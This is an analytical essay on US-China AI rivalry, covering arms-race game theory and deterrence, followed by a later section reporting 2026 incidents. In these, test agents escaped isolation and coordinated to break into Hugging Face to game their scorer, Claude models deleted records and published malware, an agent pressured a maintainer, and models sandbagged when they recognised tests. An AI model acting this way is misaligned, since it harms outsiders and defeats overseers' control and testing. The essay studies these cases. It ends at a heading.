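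What a country wants to do with a lead in AI is separate from how much it could do. The technology analyst Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes on the AI race, doubts that a lead would be decisive. He thinks success will depend on power supplies, manufacturing and how well companies and workers use AI. If he is right, a Chinese lead would give Beijing more influence but wouldn't let it dictate to the world.

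The most detailed evidence on military aims comes from CSET. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles. Many others were for ways to overcome American military strengths.

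These requests are alarming to read, but most of the technologies would be useful for defence as well as attack.

| What the PLA asked for | How a hostile China might use it | How a non-hostile China might use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors to find American ships and submarines | To keep the US Navy away during an invasion of Taiwan | To detect ships approaching the Chinese coast |
| Ways to counteract American space systems | To blind American forces at the start of a war | To make Chinese forces harder to target |
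| AI that advises commanders | To plan attacks faster | To make up for weaknesses among its officers |
| Forecasts of unrest and political tension abroad | To choose the best moment to apply pressure | To get early warning of a crisis |
| Tools to make and detect deepfakes | To deceive another country's public | To practise spotting enemy forgeries |

Probasco and colleagues point out that many armed forces, including those of the United States, Israel and Ukraine, are buying AI to help with decisions. Most of the Chinese requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. None was for a major weapons system. The study used only public documents, so it can't show what the PLA orders in secret. A request for software to plan a landing on a particular Taiwanese beach would reveal much more about intentions, just as a fleet of landing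 craft would.

The requests do show that AI progress in China will strengthen its armed forces. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA wants advanced American-designed chips and uses Chinese language models trained on American ones. An official could reasonably restrict chip exports for that reason without deciding whether China is hostile.

China's conduct in industries it already dominates is better evidence about coercion than speeches are, because restricting exports reduces Chinese exporters' sales and encourages customers to find other suppliers. In 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, and shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan largely stopped, although Beijing denied ordering an embargo. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, days after President Trump announced new tariffs. It announced much wider controls that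 October, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met.

China's restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 may have been only a defensive move in a trade war, since the United States was restricting exports of its chips at the time. China's 2010 restrictions on exports to Japan are harder to explain that way, because Japan had not restricted trade. Together, these episodes make it likely that China would use other countries' dependence on its AI as leverage in a serious dispute. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would use AI to attack anyone.

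### China's conduct on AI safety

Since August 2023, Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow rules on what their systems produce. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Content must also reflect "core socialist values", so a chatbot that gave a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre would break the rules.

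These rules are weak evidence of hostility to other countries, because a party that wants to control what people read would have made them either way. They are slightly better evidence about whether China is racing to build AGI, because complying takes developers time and money, and a government that cared above all about getting there first would have a reason to remove such burdens. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that President Trump rescinded basic US safety reporting requirements soon after taking office, then called for removing barriers to innovation. But the Chinese rules don't cover systems that companies keep from the public, so they would hardly slow a secret project.

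Chinese officials have also addressed AI dangers unrelated to censorship. In 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on the risks of frontier AI. A government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. These statements show that Chinese officials and companies know about the danger. But such statements are easy to make, and a hostile China would have as much reason as a peaceful one to avoid losing control of its own systems.

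Chan, like Remler, notes that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones. This is ambiguous evidence of Beijing's intentions. A hostile government might be glad that criminals could use the models against Americans, but companies rushing to release products would also neglect safeguards, and Chinese criminals can use the same models against Chinese victims. A decision by Beijing to delay an important Chinese model because it might help someone make a biological weapon would be clearer evidence, since it would harm a national champion to reduce a danger the whole world shares.

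### Talks with the United States

The United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the summit's new channels would achieve. China's commerce ministry announced in September that the two governments had since held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

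Xi then made a state visit to Washington. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the two sides planned another round of talks for November and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. However, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

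On November 10, Bessent said the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he presented this as a way for them to reduce shared risks while continuing to compete. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

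Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would go further than a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

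It isn't clear how much the new military pledge means. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes Xi's call to guard against AI safety risks but doesn't mention the pledge. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Without those details, a commander who approved a list of 500 targets in one minute could claim that a human had been involved.

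China could want AI talks with the United States for friendly or unfriendly reasons. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's emphasis on "strategic stability" as an attempt to prolong the trade truce and gain time. China could use that time to strengthen its armed forces if it is hostile, or to repair its economy if it is not. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn the same things about American AI.

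China's agreement to talk therefore reveals little about its intentions, but its use of the new incident channel could reveal more. Suppose a leading Chinese model escaped from a test and began copying itself onto foreign computers. Warning Washington within hours would embarrass a Chinese company and expose a weakness to China's main rival. A hostile government would be less willing to accept those consequences, though it too might send the warning if it needed American help to stop the model.

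## Does assuming the worst about China make AI more dangerous?

Neither American nor Chinese planners can be sure what the other country intends to do with AI. If both sides assume the worst and hurry, they may end up with more powerful but less tested systems. But a country that holds back while its rival hurries may fall behind permanently.

### Attack, defence and the security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis published the best-known analysis of the security dilemma. He argued that the severity of this cycle of mutual alarm depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Two neighbours who were safe behind their walls, for example, each have a reason to shoot first once cannon can destroy those walls. A peaceful state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours if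 they can see that its preparations are defensive.

| | Attack and defence look different | Attack and defence look alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack has the advantage | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggressors are dangerous | Every build-up looks like preparation for an attack, and striking first pays |
| Defence has the advantage | The safest combination | States alarm one another, but they needn't match every build-up |

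With AI, attack and defence often look alike. *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China by the American company Anthropic, describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared the model to a Gatling gun and said that China was still sharpening its swords. Anthropic reasons similarly about China, warning that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

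*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains conflicting views on how dangerous this is. Two contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Small changes could let a fleet of crop-monitoring drones scout a battlefield, and inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference would also see military and commercial secrets.

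Vaynman and Volpe think governments could make military and civilian uses distinguishable even when the underlying technology is the same. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Leading states and companies could likewise agree to put digital watermarks in military AI or run it on separate hardware. These measures might work for a targeting system, but they would do little to ease fears about a model like Mythos, which alarms foreigners even when civilians use it for repairs.

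It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence. James Fearon, another contributor, expects it to help defenders on land, because attacking troops must cross open ground and AI would make them easier to find and hit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who fear that AI will favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. In cyberspace, much depends on whether attackers or defenders get a new model first, since the same flaw can be exploited or fixed.

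Sarah Kreps, who applies Jervis's ideas to AI in the collection, thinks the main danger is that governments will misjudge a rival's AI, which is hard to count. She therefore argues that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than a long, murky approach, if governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power.

Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that racing leads companies to cut corners. He notes that in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed a release for months. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which a race discourages. She acknowledges that a country revealing its progress could lose out to one that hides it.

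### When two worst cases conflict

Suppose the United States is deciding whether to race for superintelligence. In this example, which uses invented numbers, racing would cut the chance that China gets there first from 30 to 15 percent but raise the chance that people lose control of the system from 5 to 15 percent. Let the harm from losing control be 100 and the harm from losing to China be R.

Expected loss without racing = 0.30 × R + 0.05 × 100

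Expected loss with racing = 0.15 × R + 0.15 × 100

Racing cuts the expected loss from losing to China by 0.15 × R but adds 10 to the expected loss from losing control. If we ignore its other downsides, racing is better only if R is above about 67, which means losing to China must be more than two-thirds as bad as losing control.

Planners will always race if they consider only a Chinese victory, and never if they consider only loss of control. The decision rule described earlier gives an answer, but small changes in the inputs can change it.

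| What racing does | Racing pays if losing to China costs more than |
| --- | --- |
| The original example | 67 |
| Raises the chance of losing control only to 8% | 20 |
| Raises the chance of losing control to 25% | 133 |
| Cuts China's chance to 5% | 40 |
| Cuts China's chance only to 25% | 200 |

The threshold depends only on the changes in probability. If the chance of losing control were 40 percent without a race and 50 percent with one, the threshold would still be 67. Someone who believes that AI is extremely dangerous can therefore still favour racing if they think the danger would be nearly as great without a race.

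People also disagree about how to compare the two losses. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. But a government that cares above all about its own survival might consider total subjection to a rival as bad as extinction. R would then be 100, and racing would be the better choice in the original example.

### The Manhattan Trap

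Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating even on its supporters' own assumptions. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They then describe three dangers of racing.

The first danger is war. If the United States were about to gain the power to disable China's nuclear forces, China would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before that happened. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing either. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the large data centres would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.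 Good security would stop Chinese spies from stealing the technology and erasing the American lead, but it would also make an attack look more attractive.

The second danger is loss of control. An advantage can be decisive only if AI improves too fast for others to catch up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. A system that could defeat any army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. The third danger is that victory could destroy American democracy, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the army.

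Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it believed the other would. Many supporters of racing assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Extending the invented example shows the difference. The last two columns give the expected loss to the United States.

| United States | China | Chance China is first | Chance of losing control | Loss if R is 50 | Loss if R is 80 |
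| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds back | Holds back | 30% | 5% | 20 | 29 |
| Races | Holds back | 15% | 15% | 22.5 | 27 |
| Holds back | Races | 50% | 15% | 40 | 55 |
| Races | Races | 30% | 20% | 35 | 44 |

If the harm from losing to China is 50, the United States does best by matching China, whether China races or holds back. This situation is a trust dilemma. If the harm is 80, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. If China faces the same figures, both will race, and each will face an expected harm of 44, compared with 29 if both held back.

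Katzke and Futerman say that both countries would prefer restraint as long as the chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is "non-negligible". But in the last column, racing alone adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing control and is still the better choice, so a non-negligible risk isn't enough to make restraint preferable. They need to show that the dangers of racing are large compared with the danger of losing.

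The United States doesn't need perfect trust in China to hold back. If the harm from losing is set at 50, it should hold back when it is more than two-thirds sure that China will. If the harm is set at 30, it needs to be only about 15 percent sure. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

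But the two countries would still need a way to check. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of the Manhattan Trap argument, claims that intelligence agencies could spot a superintelligence project from its data centres, its power use and its researchers' movements. But companies already build enormous data centres for commercial reasons. Satellite photographs can show roughly how much computing power a site like Horinger has, but not what its computers are training. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that monitoring would become harder if developers could build superintelligence with much less computing power or spread the work over many sites.

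#### Would the winner really dominate?

Fearon rejects the assumption that AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. To be safe from a nuclear-armed rival, a country would have to destroy all the rival's weapons at once or stop nearly every one after launch. To destroy them, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores among decoys, and get thousands of steps right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. A near-perfect missile shield would only encourage the rival to smuggle bombs in instead. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons already make it very hard to invade.

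If Fearon is right, losing the race would be much less harmful. With R at 20, the United States would do slightly better by holding back, even if China raced. China would also have less reason to attack American data centres, which would remove the main military reason to race and much of the Manhattan Trap.

His argument is more convincing for the systems countries may soon have than for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say that people speculating about what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless.

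Leaders may also be less informed than Katzke and Futerman assume. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to better use. The evidence that Beijing isn't trying to reach AGI first makes this more plausible.

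### The case for keeping a lead

The best argument for a US lead in AI is that China may race regardless of what the United States does. In every version of the example with R above 25, holding back while China races is the worst outcome for the United States. An agreement might not prevent that outcome, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Chhabra (2025) urged a Senate committee to help the United States and its allies keep "as large of a lead as possible" in AI and the technologies it could transform.

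A lead could also make AI safer. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up part of it to "get safety right". A country 18 months ahead can spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be a year ahead, while a country three months ahead would fall behind by doing the same.

Anthropic makes a similar case for a US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It expects a close race to push companies to release models with less testing and to make governments afraid to regulate. It also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

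Unlike a crash programme, Anthropic's proposals include steps that would slow China without requiring American companies to hurry: stopping chip smuggling, closing off Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in other countries, and preventing those companies from copying American models through distillation. In the original example, a policy that cut China's chance from 30 to 15 percent and left the chance of losing control at 5 percent would be worthwhile however small R was. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

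China's response could spoil this result. Anthropic writes of trying to "lock in" a lead, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance America had after the Soviet collapse. A Chinese planner who assumes the worst can point to statements like these as evidence of a threat. China's drive to make its own chips sped up after earlier American restrictions, and new ones could convince Beijing that it must race or accept permanent weakness.

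Whoever is ahead also has to use the lead for safety work, which won't happen automatically. An American company that is two years ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, so it has little time to spare unless both must meet the same standards. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about safety once it was ahead, and say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. The voluntary commitments the White House obtained in autumn 2026 weaken this objection, but they don't require anyone to use a lead for testing.

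ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the urgency, noting that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's 2026 paper puts it in 2028. Though this doesn't mean the forecast is wrong, a change of a year or two matters for a policy that depends on winning within a short window, because restrictions that gain two years may also give China a reason to compete harder for the next ten years.

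### Threatening each other's AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who chaired the 2021 US national commission on AI; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They want the United States and China to deter each other from trying to dominate through AI. They fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

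Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. If one country made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly corrupting the model's training, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Each country would expect this response and so wouldn't try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe something like this situation already exists, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

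The threat is credible because each side assumes the worst about the other, so worst-case thinking could prevent a race in this case. A government watching a rival's project would fear domination if the project succeeded and an uncontrolled AI if it failed, so it would have a reason to stop the project either way. A government that trusted its rival, or didn't believe in superintelligence, would have no reason to make the threat.

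The same thinking could also lead a government to attack a harmless project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country watches 200 foreign data-centre projects, ten of which are bids for superintelligence. Its analysts flag eight of those ten, but also 10 percent of the other 190, so 19 of the 27 projects they flag are ordinary businesses. If the country sabotaged all 27, its victims might reasonably conclude that it was trying to cripple their economy.

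Mueller argues in his chapter that threatening to retaliate against a rival's AI may not deter a country that is already losing, because it would give up its own weaker project to destroy the leader's. Small attacks can also be hard to trace. A training run might be ruined by sabotage or by an engineer's mistake, and officials who assume the worst could retaliate for an accident.

Stronger defences might make the threats more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening to fire missiles at them. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might do so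 again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments build data centres far from cities, allow some inspection of them and tell each other in advance how they would escalate. These precautions would help, especially if the two countries also agreed what counts as a forbidden project. Brundage distinguishes a threat to enforce agreed safety standards from a pre-emptive strike by a country acting only on its own suspicions. But inspections that reassure a rival can also show it where to strike, and the scheme would do little about a company that found a way to build superintelligence with ordinary computers.

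### Precautions that don't provoke a rival

Some preparations for the worst cause much less alarm than a race does. Mueller recommends better ways to trace cyberattacks, and backups that would let AI companies recover from sabotage. Neither would give the United States much new power to attack China. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Washington would find that difficult, because companies that make such claims to attract investment have much more influence on the discussion than it does.

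Brundage thinks the United States and China could agree on a few things even as rivals. Neither benefits if the other loses control of its AI, or if terrorists steal a powerful model from either country. Rendall and colleagues favour joint research on AI safety, which might succeed where treaties failed and would help the first country to reach superintelligence control it.

Safety research could also lead countries to race by making racing less dangerous. In the original example with R at 50, holding back is slightly better, with an expected loss of 20, compared with 22.5 for racing. If, because of safety research, racing raised the chance of losing control only to 8 percent, the expected loss from racing would fall to 15.5, and the United States would race. It would still be better off than before, unless China responded by racing too.

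In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for a new détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. He compares the present competition with the nuclear arms race of the late 1950s and early 1960s. The United States later negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union while still planning for a Soviet attack.

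## Can the same habits be applied to AI systems themselves?

A planner who can prepare for a Soviet attack without expecting one can prepare in the same way for an AI system that goes wrong. Some security analysts have called for such preparation since at least 2018, and since the summer of 2026 they have had real cases to study.

### Analysts who planned for danger without an enemy

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, argued that technological superiority is not the same as security, though he understood why American forces want better technology than their rivals. He expected accidents because new technologies are complex and opaque, and he predicted that the American security establishment would sometimes "lose control of what it creates". Military strength can't deter accidents the way it can deter attacks. Danzig thought the pursuit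 of superiority would even make accidents more likely, partly because rivals soon acquire a new technology and may be less careful with it.

Danzig said that "error is as important as malevolence," and he wanted the armed forces to shift some of their effort from preparing for malice to preparing for mistakes. Engineers would design systems to recover from failure as well as to perform. The United States would also help its opponents control their own systems, since a virus that escapes in one country can do damage in another. Danzig had little faith in keeping a human "in the loop". Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) reports his view that by the time a decision reaches the operator, it is probably too late.

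Other early warnings also concerned accidents and haste. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) called rushing to deploy unsafe AI a greater danger than falling behind, but said there was "no need to fear a robot uprising". CSET's *AI Accidents* warned that flawed systems could stay in use too long. Airlines and stock exchanges still rely on COBOL, a programming language from 1960, so a machine learning model from 2020 might still be running decades later.

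By 2025, analysts at RAND were counting AI systems among the possible actors. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a Senate subcommittee a list he had drawn up with his colleague Joel Predd:

- wonder weapons, such as a cyberattack that leaves a rival unable to strike back
- shifts in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI
- nonexperts who learn from AGI how to make dangerous weapons
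- "artificial entities", meaning AGI systems independent enough to count as actors on the world stage
- instability, as countries race for AGI and misjudge one another.

Under the fourth heading, Mitre described a system that escapes onto the internet, acts against its designers' intentions and, in the extreme case, resists shutdown. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave, adds his warning that progress on one problem may undermine others. For example, if the Pentagon adopted AI faster to avoid being surprised by a Chinese wonder weapon, it might hand more decisions to systems that nobody had tested properly.

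### AI agents that broke into outside systems

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Before the source was known, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the attack as a glimpse of a future in which defenders use AI to stop "adversaries' AI tools". On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models, not a hostile state, had broken in during a test. The question of who was behind the attack, which had divided players in RAND's exercise, took five days to answer.

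OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack practice targets. Investigators sent by the research organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

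Anthropic then searched its own test records and by September had found four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each case the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but someone had accidentally left it connected. One model downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. Another published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed.

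Britain's AI Security Institute had similar trouble in 10 of its 122 test runs, when agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In the worst case, an agent created fake identities and pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

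The damage in all these cases was small compared with a serious attack by a hostile state. But the cases show that AI agents can harm outsiders when no government, criminal or company has told them to.

### How officials and commentators classified the incidents

CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), published six days after OpenAI's announcement, gives the clearest verdict of any security think tank. It calls the attack "a clear example of AI misalignment" and stresses that no human directed it. It recommends more alignment research, oversight of models that companies use only internally, mandatory incident reporting, and more money for the government's AI testing centre. None of these recommendations concerns China, although CNAS had published Remler's report on Chinese models only six weeks earlier.

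Former officials also recognised that AI can cause harm when no enemy is involved. Sasha Baker, once the Pentagon's acting policy chief, now runs national security policy at OpenAI. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, she said that an agent could cause harm without "nefarious intent" if it didn't understand its limits. Her employer benefits from that description, but it matches what the investigators found. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of the federal cybersecurity agency, told Nextgov in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) that authorised security testing could start a similar incident in government.

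Serving officials used more familiar categories. CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* reports that in a September speech Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, described responsible handling of AI as keeping it from "people who would do us harm, our adversaries". He also said that AI had created no new set of problems in finding software flaws or writing code, and had only exposed decades of neglect. An FBI official said much the same. Anthropic had disclosed its fourth incident that week.

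Cairncross's remarks fit the claim that officials look for enemies first. But his job is to protect networks, and a well-defended network is safer from any intruder, whether or not an enemy sent it. The incident also fits badly into a story about rivalry with China. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) pointed out that an American model had attacked an American company, and that a Chinese open model had offered a means of defence.

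Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos saw the breach as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" (McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*). The labels matter because each suggests a different fix. If the problem was containment, companies should seal their test environments; if it was neglected security, the victims should fix their software; and if it was misalignment, developers should change how models behave.

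All three descriptions are partly right, since better isolation, stronger defences or a better-behaved model could each have prevented harm. But isolation and defences must keep improving as models get better at finding flaws. A model that stops when it detects that its target is real does no harm even if both fail. Anthropic accepts that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but says Claude should behave well when other protections fail.

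### Capability tests as threat assessment

Developers already judge AI systems by what they can do, much as a military planner counts a rival's tanks without asking whether the rival means to use them. In a typical hacking test, a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards to see the most it can do, including tasks the safeguards would normally block.

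The American government has begun to do this too. An executive order of June 2026 required national security agencies to create classified tests for models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks. Nextgov reports that the government can test such models for up to 30 days before their wider release. This applies the first habit, judging by capability, to American companies, so the habit needn't lead analysts to China. But in August the White House left open-weight models out of the programme. By that habit's standard the exception is strange, because anyone can download an open-weight model, whatever their intentions, and no one can recall it.

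Testers can miss an AI system's abilities in ways that have no close parallel in counting tanks. CNAS notes that some models deliberately do worse when they recognise a test. A group of agents may also be able to do things that one agent can't. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, so a test of a single copy would have underestimated what the group could do.

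Rare behaviour is hard to catch as well. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six test runs, which it found among roughly 141,000 in which Claude might have reached the internet. That is about one run in 23,500. If every run carried the same risk, the chance of seeing no break-in during 1,000 runs would be

(1 − 1/23,500)^1,000 = about 96 percent

The British institute saw unauthorised actions in 8 percent of its runs. Its count includes less serious actions, but the gap also suggests that a model's behaviour depends a lot on the situation testers put it in. Anthropic says it saw no warning of misalignment this severe in its pre-release checks, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real.

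Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, argues that governments can't yet base systematic rules on capabilities alone. It suggests relying for now on measures outside the model. Capability tests are also risky because they can trigger the behaviour being tested, whereas photographing a tank regiment doesn't make it move. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins all happened during tests of how well a model could hack.

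### Finding out what a model is trying to do

Analysts neglected Soviet intentions partly because they had little evidence of them. Investigators have far more evidence about an AI model. METR's team had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the reasoning each agent wrote down as it worked. According to early accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. A month later, METR concluded that they did so mainly to understand how the test was scored. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

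METR's conclusion has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, some of the agents' communication was missing from the data, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

A model's account of its reasons can mislead investigators, just as a government's can. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets, apparently because they mistook the targets for part of a simulation. The models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. By September, Anthropic thought it had trusted those statements too much, because the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

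Anthropic reached that view by returning a model to a point partway through an incident, changing the evidence in front of it and letting it continue. No one can do this with a foreign leader, though an Israeli analyst would have learned a great deal from replaying Sadat's decisions of 1973 with one fact changed. Claude Mythos 5, which behaved worst, usually kept attacking as the evidence that the target was real grew clearer, and stopped only when it was unmistakable. Another model had stopped unprompted in the original incident but kept going in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

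Anthropic found that the models pursued their assigned task recklessly, but it found no goals beyond that task and no attempt to hide what they had done. The company was judging its own products, though it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

Developers can change a model's behaviour as well as study it. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30 percent of the time. We could use these rates in place of intent in Singer's formula, with invented capability scores of 0.6 for Mythos 5 and 0.8 for a newer model.

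Older model = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Newer model = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

The newer model is more dangerous than the older one if judged by capability alone, but half as dangerous if behaviour is also counted. Analysts who still neglected intentions would miss this and could not credit a developer for making a model safer. The 30 percent figure is uncertain, however, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. The test therefore can't show what they would do to a real target.

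### Copies and deterrence

Armies take years to build, but a company with enough chips can start thousands of copies of a model almost at once. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million top programmers "at the touch of a button". An assessment based on one copy, or on last month's count, could be badly out of date.

Copies of a model also share its flaws. If 100 human guards each have a 1 percent chance of letting an intruder in, and their mistakes are independent, they will almost never all fail on the same night. If 100 copies of one model replace them, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a flaw a particular trick can exploit, there is a 1 percent chance that the trick will work on every copy.

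Deterrence, the usual answer to a capable enemy, may not work on AI systems. Danzig was concerned with accidents, which threats cannot prevent. A misaligned system is a harder case because it has a goal and might change course to avoid a penalty. METR found that the Hugging Face agents expected the scorer to disqualify them for cheating, but they responded by looking for ways round the check. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the others, so threatening to fail them would presumably have had little effect.

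A test score is a mild punishment, so this is weak evidence about what might deter a future system. Developers who are still in control of a model also have better options than threats, because they can retrain it or turn it off. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrence scheme aimed at the governments behind AI projects. Those governments can understand a threat and have a lot to lose.

### Preparing for loss of control

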